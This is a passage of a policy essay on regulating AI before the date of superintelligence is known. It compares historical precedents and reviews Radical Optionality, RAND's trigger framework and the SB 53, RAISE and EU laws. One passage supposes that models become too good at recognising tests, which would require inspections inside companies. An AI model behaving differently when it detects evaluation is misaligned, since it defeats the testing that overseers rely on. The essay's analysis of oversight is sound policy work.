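*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal on LessWrong, explains this with the board game Othello. A plan for the whole game based on the opponent's most likely moves becomes useless once the opponent makes an unlikely one. A team using RDM would instead test general strategies on billions of games. It might find that always turning over the most pieces works terribly, while keeping as many moves open as possible works fairly well until the endgame. The player can then start with the second strategy and prepare another for the endgame.

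The table is small enough to do this by hand. Say a policy fails if its regret is above 15. Waiting fails in an early or middle arrival, light rules fail only in an early one, and strict rules fail only in a late one. Light rules therefore need to be strengthened against an early arrival. Suppose the government adds an emergency power to halt development, prepared in advance but used only if needed. If this lowers the early loss from 80 to 65 and adds 1 to each of the other losses, the regrets become 5, 1 and 3, and the revised policy doesn't fail in any of the three cases.

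A follower of maximin would still prefer strict rules, whose worst loss is 60, and someone 95% sure of a late arrival would still wait. But people with a wide range of views in between could accept the revised policy without first agreeing on the date. The figure of 65 is invented, and a real study would have to test whether a government would use such a power in time and whether companies could get around it.

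RDM doesn't remove judgement either. Somebody has to decide what counts as failure, and light rules would have passed without revision if the limit had been 25 instead of 15. The model may also leave out whatever goes wrong in practice. When a policy still fails in some futures, people have to decide how much those futures worry them, though that is a narrower question than when superintelligence will arrive.

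Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of AI regulation in 2025 or 2026. The Othello proposal also reports no known work of this kind, but suggests that existing software could support it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also addresses deep uncertainty and recommends early action that governments can scale up and adjust, but it offers principles rather than simulations.

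The closest application is *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG. Its evaluators considered more than 40 policies for Europe in five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement. They scored each policy on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the futures, and kept 20. The 20 include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and funding safety research, but also simplifying Europe's digital regulation.

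This exercise is useful, but it relies on experts' scores where RDM would use thousands of simulated futures, and five futures can easily miss the combination of conditions that would make a policy fail. CFG also warns against adopting only some of the 20 measures, because it thinks that could leave Europe with fragmented capabilities. This makes it harder to call the plan robust, since one of the measures is a unified European capital market, whose political feasibility CFG itself rates as low.

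The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, also gives officials five futures to test their policies against. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), they range from slower progress than expected to a takeoff. Because the scenarios cover only the next four years, officials can use them to test whether a rule would work if superintelligence arrived early, but not to estimate the cost of keeping the rule until 2047.

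## What happened when earlier decisions were taken before the evidence was in?

Four earlier decisions, on the ozone layer, climate change, genetic engineering in the laboratory, and genetically modified crops in Europe, give some evidence of what governments do in the years after they choose. Comparing two decision rules using invented losses can show where the rules disagree, but it can't provide this evidence.

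### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam and spray cans because they were cheap, stable and nontoxic. In March 1985, 28 countries agreed in Vienna to share information about CFCs and, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* recounts, gave the UN's environment programme the power to start treaty negotiations. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

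Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol from December 1986 to September 1987, before scientists had settled whether CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that computer models had given different and often contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. Instruments hadn't detected the ozone loss that the theory predicted over the middle latitudes, or any of the predicted harm. The discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole suspected CFCs, but proof came only in March 1988, six months after governments adopted the treaty.

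Some American officials wanted to do less. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) includes a declassified memo from early 1987 in which a White House fellow, Paul Gigot, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. President Reagan's economic advisers were sceptical too, until they estimated that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20% would avoid about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. At that ratio, the cut was worth making even if the theory had only a 2% chance of being right. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June 1987 that he didn't have the answers, but six days later he approved the stronger American position, a total cut of 50%.

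The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency had argued that stopping at a 20% cut might in some ways be worse than no treaty, because people would think governments had dealt with the problem. Someone could say the same of a reporting duty for AI. But on the advisers' figures, the first step would save more than 90% of the lives, and the further 30% cut would save only about 79,000 more. The 50% cut was also far too weak, because by itself it would have slowed the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine without stopping it.

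The treaty succeeded because governments kept tightening it. Article 6 of UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires them to assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. They can speed up the cuts for a listed substance without a new round of ratification, by a vote if necessary. The first such changes, set out in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), took effect about eight months after governments agreed to them in London. Rich countries promised there to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The list of controlled substances has grown from 8 to over 90.

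Estimates of the cost of limiting CFCs vary. Vogelsberg, in *An industry perspective*, put it at several tens of billions of dollars, much of it not yet spent when he wrote. A study for Environment Canada (1997), covering 1987 to 2060, found that the benefits were about twice the costs, without counting the value of lives saved. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, found that forecasts from 1986 had substantially overstated the cost of limiting the two main CFCs but somewhat understated it for a third, and that forecasts from 1988 were too low. This record is more mixed than people often suggest when they cite CFCs as proof that forecasters exaggerate the cost of regulation.

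One critic of the treaty, Lieberman, argued in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that the threat had been much less serious than people had said. He wrote it for a free-market think tank more than ten years after the treaty. Nobody can observe a world without the treaty, but recent measurements count against his argument. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reported that unusual weather made this year's Antarctic ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. A scientist quoted in the report said the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

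The negotiators also made a mistake that took decades to discover. They exempted chemicals used as raw materials for other products because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6% and estimated that it could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years. That is modest harm from an error in a treaty written so early, because ozone loss is gradual and governments can still correct the treaty.

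### Ten more years of climate change

In the early 1990s, several researchers studied the consequences of going slowly on climate change for a decade while learning more. Michael Schlesinger and Xingjian Jiang calculated in 1991 that a ten-year delay in cutting emissions would add only a little to eventual warming. *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compared the costs of two policies for 1992 to 2002. The moderate policy relied on energy conservation alone, while the aggressive one also switched to cleaner fuels. After 2002, both followed the cheapest path that kept warming below a target.

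The cheaper policy depended on the target and on climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles:

| Climate sensitivity | The moderate start is cheaper if the target is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |

Both policies in this study reduced emissions, and it didn't test doing nothing, although people sometimes cite it as support for waiting. *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices*, a follow-up by Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt, added sudden shifts, such as a change in ocean circulation. These shifts raised the long-run cost but barely changed how the two starting policies compared, unless the climate suddenly became more sensitive.

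Manne and Richels, in *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (1992), treated climate policy as a form of insurance. They combined a model of energy technologies with one of the whole economy to find the cheapest mix of cutting emissions, developing cleaner technology and resolving scientific uncertainty. They thought a government needed to make fewer immediate precautionary cuts when the prospects for research were better. Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, similarly wanted governments to concentrate on research, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries instead of emission targets.

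The advice was reasonable, but governments followed only the half about not hurrying. Public spending on energy research in rich countries fell during the 1990s. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly 15% between 1992 and 2002, and by 2024 they were about two-thirds above the 1992 level. In the models, a ten-year delay cost little because serious action was assumed to begin in year eleven.

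Scientists also learned more slowly than the modelers assumed. Parson and Karwat note in *Sequential climate change policy* that most studies of this kind had just two decision points, with the uncertainty gone by the second. But the standard range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C in both 1979 and 2013. The UN's climate panel narrowed it in 2021 to a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. For a sensitivity of 3°C, interpolating between the first two rows of the table gives a threshold of about 2.3°C. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C, so by the study's arithmetic the aggressive start would have been cheaper.

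The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, largely because Germany, China and others subsidised panels while they were still expensive and manufacturers learned from making them. A defender of waiting can point out that a country that had replaced its power stations in 1995 would have overpaid for clean energy. But if every country had waited, cheap solar power would have taken much longer to arrive.

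The small penalty for delaying emissions cuts doesn't apply to superintelligence. Delaying those cuts by a year is certain to add a little warming, while delaying an AI rule by a year will probably do no harm but could do an enormous amount.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody knew whether this was possible.

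In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. Scientists appear to have complied. The following February, about 150 people, mostly researchers, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned a few experiments outright.

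The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, but they still made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, and returned without having cloned it. That September, the start-up Genentech announced that it had made human insulin using a gene built from synthetic DNA, which the rules treated more leniently.

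Meanwhile the NIH paid for experiments to test the danger. Its scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the virus far less infectious in that form than by itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special approval. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have put controls into law, but passed none. If it had passed one, loosening the controls might have taken much longer.

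No known outbreak of disease has come from this research. That doesn't show that the rules prevented one, and the later experiments suggest that there was little to prevent. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. It was a fairly minor one, in which some laboratories lost a year or two. Biologists could not have known in 1974 that they were mistaken, and their precautions also let researchers find out safely.

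### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European precaution over genetically modified (GM) organisms began in much the same way. A 1990 directive required governments to assess each organism before anyone released it into the environment, and the EU approved several crops in the mid-1990s. Then in March 1996, after years of reassurance, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle. Many Europeans stopped trusting official statements about food, just as the first American GM soya was about to arrive.

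The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and traceability. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 but has approved hardly any GM crops for cultivation since. A variety of insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 is still the only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain.

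A lack of evidence was not the reason for this. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. But approving a crop required a qualified majority of member states, which supporters could rarely get, and when the states deadlocked the Commission often put off deciding. One company applied in 2001 to sell another insect-resistant maize to farmers. Twelve years later, a European court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application.

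Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that European farmers would earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they could grow GM crops wherever it made sense. That is small compared with EU farm subsidies of more than €50 billion a year. The loss of research may matter more. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, citing the technology's lack of acceptance in Europe.

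The best economic defence of the moratorium is based on option value, since nobody can recall a gene that has spread to wild plants. In 2004, Matty Demont, Justus Wesseler and Eric Tollens applied this reasoning to sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller. Keeping the crop out cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits, but they calculated that the moratorium was still correct if the average household valued the possible irreversible damage at about €1 a year or more. Many Europeans would surely have paid that much to avoid the risk. Europeans may also not want these crops, and a democracy can reject them without proof of harm.

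That defence is stronger for the first few years than for the next twenty, because two decades of experience elsewhere had little effect on European approvals. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory. In 2018 a court decided that the old rules also covered gene editing, which can change a plant without adding foreign DNA. It took until December 2025 for negotiators to agree to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of those rules.

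### How AI compares

| Case | How the harm would arrive | Substitutes | Who had to agree | Revision in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Over decades | Known but undeveloped for the main uses | A few large producers and their governments, then every country | Repeated tightening |
| Climate | Over decades, with possible sudden shifts | Expensive at first, cheap later | Nearly every country and industry | Slow tightening, long after the first warnings |
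| Recombinant DNA | Possibly a sudden outbreak | Weakened bacteria and safer methods | A small profession with a few main funders | Loosening within three years |
| GM crops in Europe | Gradual, perhaps irreversible | Conventional crops | A qualified majority of EU states | Very little for two decades |
| Superintelligence | Possibly sudden and irreversible | Narrower AI for some purposes | A few leading companies and two main countries, with others close behind | Too early to say |

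The parties to the Montreal Protocol could sign an inadequate treaty in 1987 and repair it in 1990 because the harm was gradual, and three more years of CFCs did limited damage. Benedick also stresses that ozone negotiators knew they faced a global and fatal danger within decades, whereas nobody could yet say how soon climate change would become serious. Superintelligence is more like climate change in that respect, but its harm might come as suddenly as the outbreak that biologists feared in 1974. If it did, there might be no time to repair a weak rule.

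The availability of substitutes greatly helped efforts to protect the ozone layer. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified the leading replacement by 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. DuPont was still telling Congress in 1987 that the science was inconclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Once the treaty guaranteed a market for replacements, the companies best placed to sell them had much less reason to resist, and countries could give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators. Specialised AI for medicine or engineering could similarly provide some of what people hope for from superintelligence, but a company that wants the world's most capable system has no substitute for it.

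AI involves more parties than recombinant DNA research did, but fewer than climate change does. A handful of companies lead the field, so an agreement among them could achieve a lot quickly. But AI companies answer to investors and compete across borders, whereas Berg's colleagues depended on a few public funders and had little money at stake. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months, and none of the leading ones publicly did.

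The cases differ most in what happened when people couldn't agree. Deadlock in Europe kept a crop off the market, so its opponents needed only to prevent a decision, whereas deadlock in climate policy let emissions continue, which suited those who opposed limits. The NIH avoided deadlock because it could change its own guidelines, and the ozone treaty reduced it with fixed reviews and the option of a vote. For AI, a promise to review a rule later would therefore achieve little unless the law also specifies who may change the rule and what applies in the meantime.

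Review dates don't guarantee agreement either. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties to the Montreal Protocol could not agree on arrangements for new atmospheric monitoring stations at their November 2026 meeting, though they all accepted that monitoring matters. But when negotiations under the Protocol fail, a working treaty remains in place, which is better than having no rule or a ban that nobody can lift.

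### What four cases can't show

We can't estimate how often early rules work from four cases, especially four chosen because they support different conclusions. Even a random sample of four would be weak evidence. If early rules succeeded half the time, all four would still turn out well one time in sixteen.

Whether early action looks wise also depends on which cases are listed. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing illness. Early action would look rash if this case replaced ozone. An American drug reviewer kept thalidomide off the market before anyone knew it was harmful, and using that case instead of GM crops would make early action look wise. A fair count would need a list of decisions chosen without regard to how they turned out, but historians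 mostly write about decisions with memorable outcomes.

A list of past cases also can't include a danger that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. Every earlier society that waited for evidence about a possible extinction survived, but that is therefore weak evidence that waiting is safe. It also isn't evidence that AI could kill everyone. People who think it could have to argue for that from what they know about AI, not from past cases like ozone.

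## Which rules are worth having whichever date proves right?

A robust measure works acceptably well whichever credible date proves right. The ozone treaty came close to this because governments kept changing it. A rule can also be robust if it imposes so little burden that nobody would much regret having it early. The best-developed proposals of 2026 combine both approaches, with light measures now and stricter ones that start, stop or change with the evidence.

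### Preparing to regulate

The fullest such proposal is *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while quickly building the ability to regulate it well. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
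2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good and harm it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

A preview version of *Radical Optionality* had a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The argument is stronger without it, because someone as worried as Irving would reject that assumption but could accept the other four. The list also omits the premise that superintelligence could do grave and irreversible harm, so someone who expects AI to be mostly benign can still agree that a government should understand a technology that changes warfare. Bullock (2026) makes a shorter version of the case, which assumes only some possibility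 of transformative AI within about 15 years. Even Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, could accept that.

Winter and Bullock take the case for leaving AI to the market seriously. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. But, like Tegmark, they point out that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the market. If transformative AI has comparable military uses, some regulation is coming anyway, and an unprepared government may panic and regulate harshly and badly. So even people who dislike regulation have a reason to want competent regulators.

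One argument against strict early rules is that governments are very bad at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss the further danger that a government following the European precautionary approach will write rules it lacks the expertise to enforce.

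The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on preparation. They write that even a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify the cost a thousand times over. That goes too far. Under the illustrative values used to calculate what delay costs, a 10% chance of grave harm and harm of $100 trillion, a measure with a 5% chance of averting a thousandth of the expected harm is worth $500 million. That is a lot more than the United States spends, and would fund three or four bodies the size of Britain's original AI taskforce, but it isn't unlimited. Political capital is even scarcer, since a legislature that spends a year on one AI bill may not pass another.

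### Would the burden on companies be negligible?

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost instead. This is true of some but doubtful for others.

They would start with rules on sharing information. Companies would publish whatever they can reveal without helping competitors, and send more sensitive details, such as safety test results, to a government agency in confidence. As an example of a light burden, they cite a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 and later abandoned, which they describe as about five companies each sending one email every few months. But the Bureau estimated that complying would take about 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. For five companies, that is 1,000 hours each, or half of one employee's time, which is still negligible for a company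 that spends billions on computing. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often.

Winter and Bullock next propose audits to check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them. They concede that audits are more burdensome than reports. The burden depends on the company's size. If reporting and audits together cost $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 1% for one with $500 million and 10% for one with $50 million. The claim that the burdens are negligible therefore holds only if the rules exempt small companies.

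Protecting whistleblowers burdens an honest employer very little, mainly through the occasional frivolous lawsuit. Californian law already protects employees who report that their company has broken a law. But a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. Winter and Bullock think it would probably have been legal to release a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview without warning. They support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would protect whistleblowers who report substantial and specific dangers to the public. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report a hazard.

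Winter and Bullock also want regulators, not legislators, to define which models a rule covers, so that the definition can keep up with the technology. SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the cutoff would have taken a new bill. An updatable definition costs companies nothing at first, but they can't know what it will cover in five years, which may affect where they decide to build.

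The claim is weakest for security. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company can hold back a dangerous model, but not from a foreign government that has already stolen the weights. *Radical Optionality* therefore proposes detailed security standards that are nominally voluntary, but companies would have to meet them to get federal grants and contracts. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service would probably also require limiting what researchers can access and vetting new hires, which would slow research every day. That may well be worth it, but the slowdown isn't negligible. The institute admits in its announcement of *Radical Optionality* that some safety measures hinder innovation.

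The government would bear almost all of the cost of the remaining measures. They include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, permanent legal status and more money, and creating a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call in during an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as CAISI receives. Hiring takes skilled people away from companies, but losing a few hundred to the civil service would hardly slow the industry.

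### Industry convenience and political will

The Future of Life Institute's interview with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, discusses two obvious objections to the plan: that it suits the AI industry, and that it assumes political will that governments lack.

The plan suits some of the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 456* that he agrees with all of the plan's recommendations and has advocated many of them for years. A company under pressure to accept real limits might be glad to file reports instead.

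Bullock writes that he expects capable regulators to help companies as well as the public in the long run. If AI progress produces a sudden public demand for regulation, companies may prefer a government that can respond in a targeted way. This is a fair answer, since a rule can be good for a company and for everyone else. The objection is still right that reports and evaluations could become a reason to put off anything stricter. Winter and Bullock address this only by saying that people who want stricter rules should support theirs too and keep campaigning.

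Winter and Bullock argue that their measures are at least more politically realistic than the alternatives. California and New York have passed transparency laws, whereas a treaty banning frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future. They also report evidence against their argument. Nearly everyone, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration, says publicly that governments should test AI models, yet people in Washington have treated a Senate bill to set up federal testing as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. In 2023, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. The plan needs less political will than a ban, but far more than the United States has shown so far, especially if it includes "almost unlimited" spending.

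Winter and Bullock left out broader emergency powers because a government might misuse them. They had watched the US government use powers meant for foreign adversaries against Anthropic in a contract dispute. They think information-gathering and testing are much less open to abuse. Clark is less sure, noting that a sufficiently motivated government can usually turn an authority into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined. A law can partly protect against this by specifying what the government may do with the information, as well as what companies must provide.

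### RAND's framework

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues arrive at similar measures by asking which mistake would be worse. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and governments could respond with chaotic rules. If it arrives in 2050 and governments prepared in the 2020s, they will have paid early for evaluators, technical staff and monitoring, all of which are useful anyway.

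The asymmetry holds for that kind of spending but is much less clear for restrictions, which can favour large companies, concentrate power in a few laboratories and hinder people using current models for defence. Officials are likely to underweight these harms because they are diffuse and slow, whereas failures to prepare are vivid and easy to blame on someone.

The review counts expertise, testing capacity, the tracking of trends and international forums as robust investments, useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050 and whether or not it resembles today's systems. Other strategies depend on the date. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI is coming soon, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it is far off. Sarma and colleagues want governments to say openly when a policy is a bet on a date and to plan how they would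 change course.

They concede that under the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations wouldn't be ready in time. So the robust investments depend on superintelligence arriving later than 2027. If it arrives next year, an institute that takes thirteen months to publish its first results will have contributed nothing. Some measures would still help, such as whistleblower protection that applies from the day it becomes law, or more access for existing testers.

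Different policies should also respond to different signals. Security rules should depend on what AI can do in tests, even before anyone sells it. Support for research and training should stay steady, because stopping and restarting it with every new forecast is wasteful. Policies on jobs can mostly follow observed changes in wages, employment and productivity, but a government has to build unemployment insurance and retraining programmes years before it needs them. If AI automates many kinds of office work at once, retraining may not help, because there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

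The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to a critic who agrees that AI has affected jobs slowly, with unemployment below 5%, but fears it will quickly become dangerous in hacking and biology. He wants restrictions on what companies can release, and the essay sets out the downsides of such intervention. His view illustrates why the signals should be separate. With a single signal, he would have to call AI either slow or fast overall, and could not choose one policy for jobs and another for hacking and biology.

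Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers for reassessing policy. A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, at which a rule starts, tightens or is due for review. Their examples include AI taking over more than 50% of AI research and AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a strategic response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and a series of benchmarks that were supposed to last, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance once AI reaches them.

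One chapter of their own review puts AI well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of novel reasoning, while another reports a score of about 85%. A law tied to that benchmark could have been out of date before it passed.

The history can also support the opposite conclusion. Governments did nothing at each milestone partly because nothing obliged them to act. A trigger that leads only to discussion may change very little if officials can always decide that the latest threshold didn't matter. A sensible compromise is to make the less burdensome responses automatic and leave the more burdensome ones to a vote. For instance, crossing a threshold could immediately give outside testers more access and require the legislature to vote on a restriction drafted beforehand.

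### Rules that change with the evidence

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that companies and governments commit in advance to having certain protections in place if AI gains a certain dangerous ability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must not release it without safeguards that reliably prevent this. People who disagree about when AI will gain the ability, or whether it ever will, can agree on the commitment. If the sceptics are right, the commitment requires almost nothing, because its condition is not met.

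AI companies adopted commitments like these voluntarily, and some have acted on them, but a company can change its own commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors went ahead. A law can remove that excuse by binding all the companies at once, at least within one country.

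A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, and a review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule while it stays in force. The difference matters when legislators can't agree, because a rule with a review clause then continues while one with a sunset clause lapses. Several American surveillance powers that Congress first made temporary after the attacks of September 2001 lapsed this way in 2020. A review clause is better for a light reporting duty, because keeping the duty too long does little harm and losing it just before superintelligence arrives could do a lot. A burdensome restriction needs a sunset clause more, because it could hold back useful technology for decades if it proved unnecessary. Neither clause should depend only on the calendar, since a five-year review set in 2026 falls in 2031, after Kokotajlo's median date.

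Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues went further in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), which sets out a planning method and illustrates it with water management in the Netherlands, where planners don't know how fast the sea will rise. They first list possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. A dyke might be adequate until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could happen in 2060 or after 2100. The planners then draw something like an underground railway map, showing which actions could follow when one fails and which early choices would close off later ones. They choose what to do first, decide which signs to monitor, and set triggers early enough that the next action is ready in time.

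A plan that depends on conditions instead of dates suits AI because nobody has to agree on whether those conditions will arise in 2027 or 2047. A government could begin with reporting duties and rely mainly on them while outside testers can still establish what models can do. If models became too good at recognising tests, the government would move to compulsory inspections inside companies. If AI took over most AI research, it would need whatever stronger measure it had prepared.

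The method has an important weakness when applied to AI, because the danger may follow the warning sign before a government can act. The sea rises by only millimetres a year, so a water planner who sees the sign has decades to build the next dyke.

### A worked trigger

Take RAND's suggestion of AI doing more than 50% of AI research, and suppose the danger becomes acute at 90%. (That figure, like the others in this example, is only illustrative.) A government needs three months to measure the share and confirm the result. If it then has to pass a new law at California's speed, the law takes effect twelve months later, so the total delay is fifteen months. If it passed the law beforehand and needs only three months to bring it into force, the total is six. The trigger has to sit below the danger level by at least as much as the share will rise during the delay:

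trigger = 90% − (monthly rise × months of delay)

| Monthly rise in the share | Trigger if the law is still to be written | Trigger if the law is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 75% | 84% |
| 2.5 percentage points | 52.5% | 75% |
| 5 percentage points | 15% | 60% |

A 50% trigger is safe at the two slower speeds. At 5 percentage points a month, it comes 35 points too late if the government still has to write the law, but comfortably early if the law is ready. Writing the law in advance therefore lets a government wait for stronger evidence before restricting anything, which should appeal to people who worry about premature rules.

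The law also has to specify how to measure whether the threshold has been met. Suppose AI takes over eight of the ten kinds of task in a laboratory, and these used to fill 40% of researchers' time. AI's share of the work is then 80% if tasks are counted, which sets off the trigger, but 40% if hours are counted, which doesn't. If the researchers then spend all their time on the other two kinds of task, a survey asking how much of their current work AI does could give an answer near zero. The least bad measure is probably hours, counted against a fixed list of tasks from before the automation.

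Measurement errors cause false alarms. If the true share is 45% and the measurement has a standard error of 10 percentage points, each reading has about a 31% chance of coming out above 50%. With four independent readings in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77%. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts this to 23%, but adds three months to the delay.

The company is in the best position to take the measurement, as Sarma and colleagues say. But they expect individual companies to be reluctant, partly from fear of what regulators would do with the result. If restrictions start at 50%, a company has an incentive to find a figure just below that. So an outside assessor should check the company's logs, and should have a legal right to see them, which METR did not have at Anthropic.

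Even a good measurement may not give a clear answer. Suppose a rule had been set to take effect once AI progress reached twice its earlier pace. METR's central measurement at Anthropic this autumn was just below that, and other reasonable methods gave figures well above and below it. Lawyers could have argued for months about whether the threshold had been reached. The law should therefore specify which method counts and who decides when the result is close. If the automatic response is only more frequent reporting, whoever decides can safely favour acting.

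### Three laws to compare

California, New York and the European Union have all enacted early, low-cost rules. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a recognised way to meet those duties.

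| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 | Presumed to apply above 10^25 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any provider of a covered model |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework and report to a new state office | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model |
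| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

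All three let companies decide most of their safety measures. SB 53 also requires the largest companies it covers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. These summaries are valuable because outsiders who studied only released models could have missed this year's acceleration. Companies that follow the European code must do more than either state law requires, including getting outside evaluations of most covered models. The code also covers many more models and, unlike the state laws, has no revenue floor.

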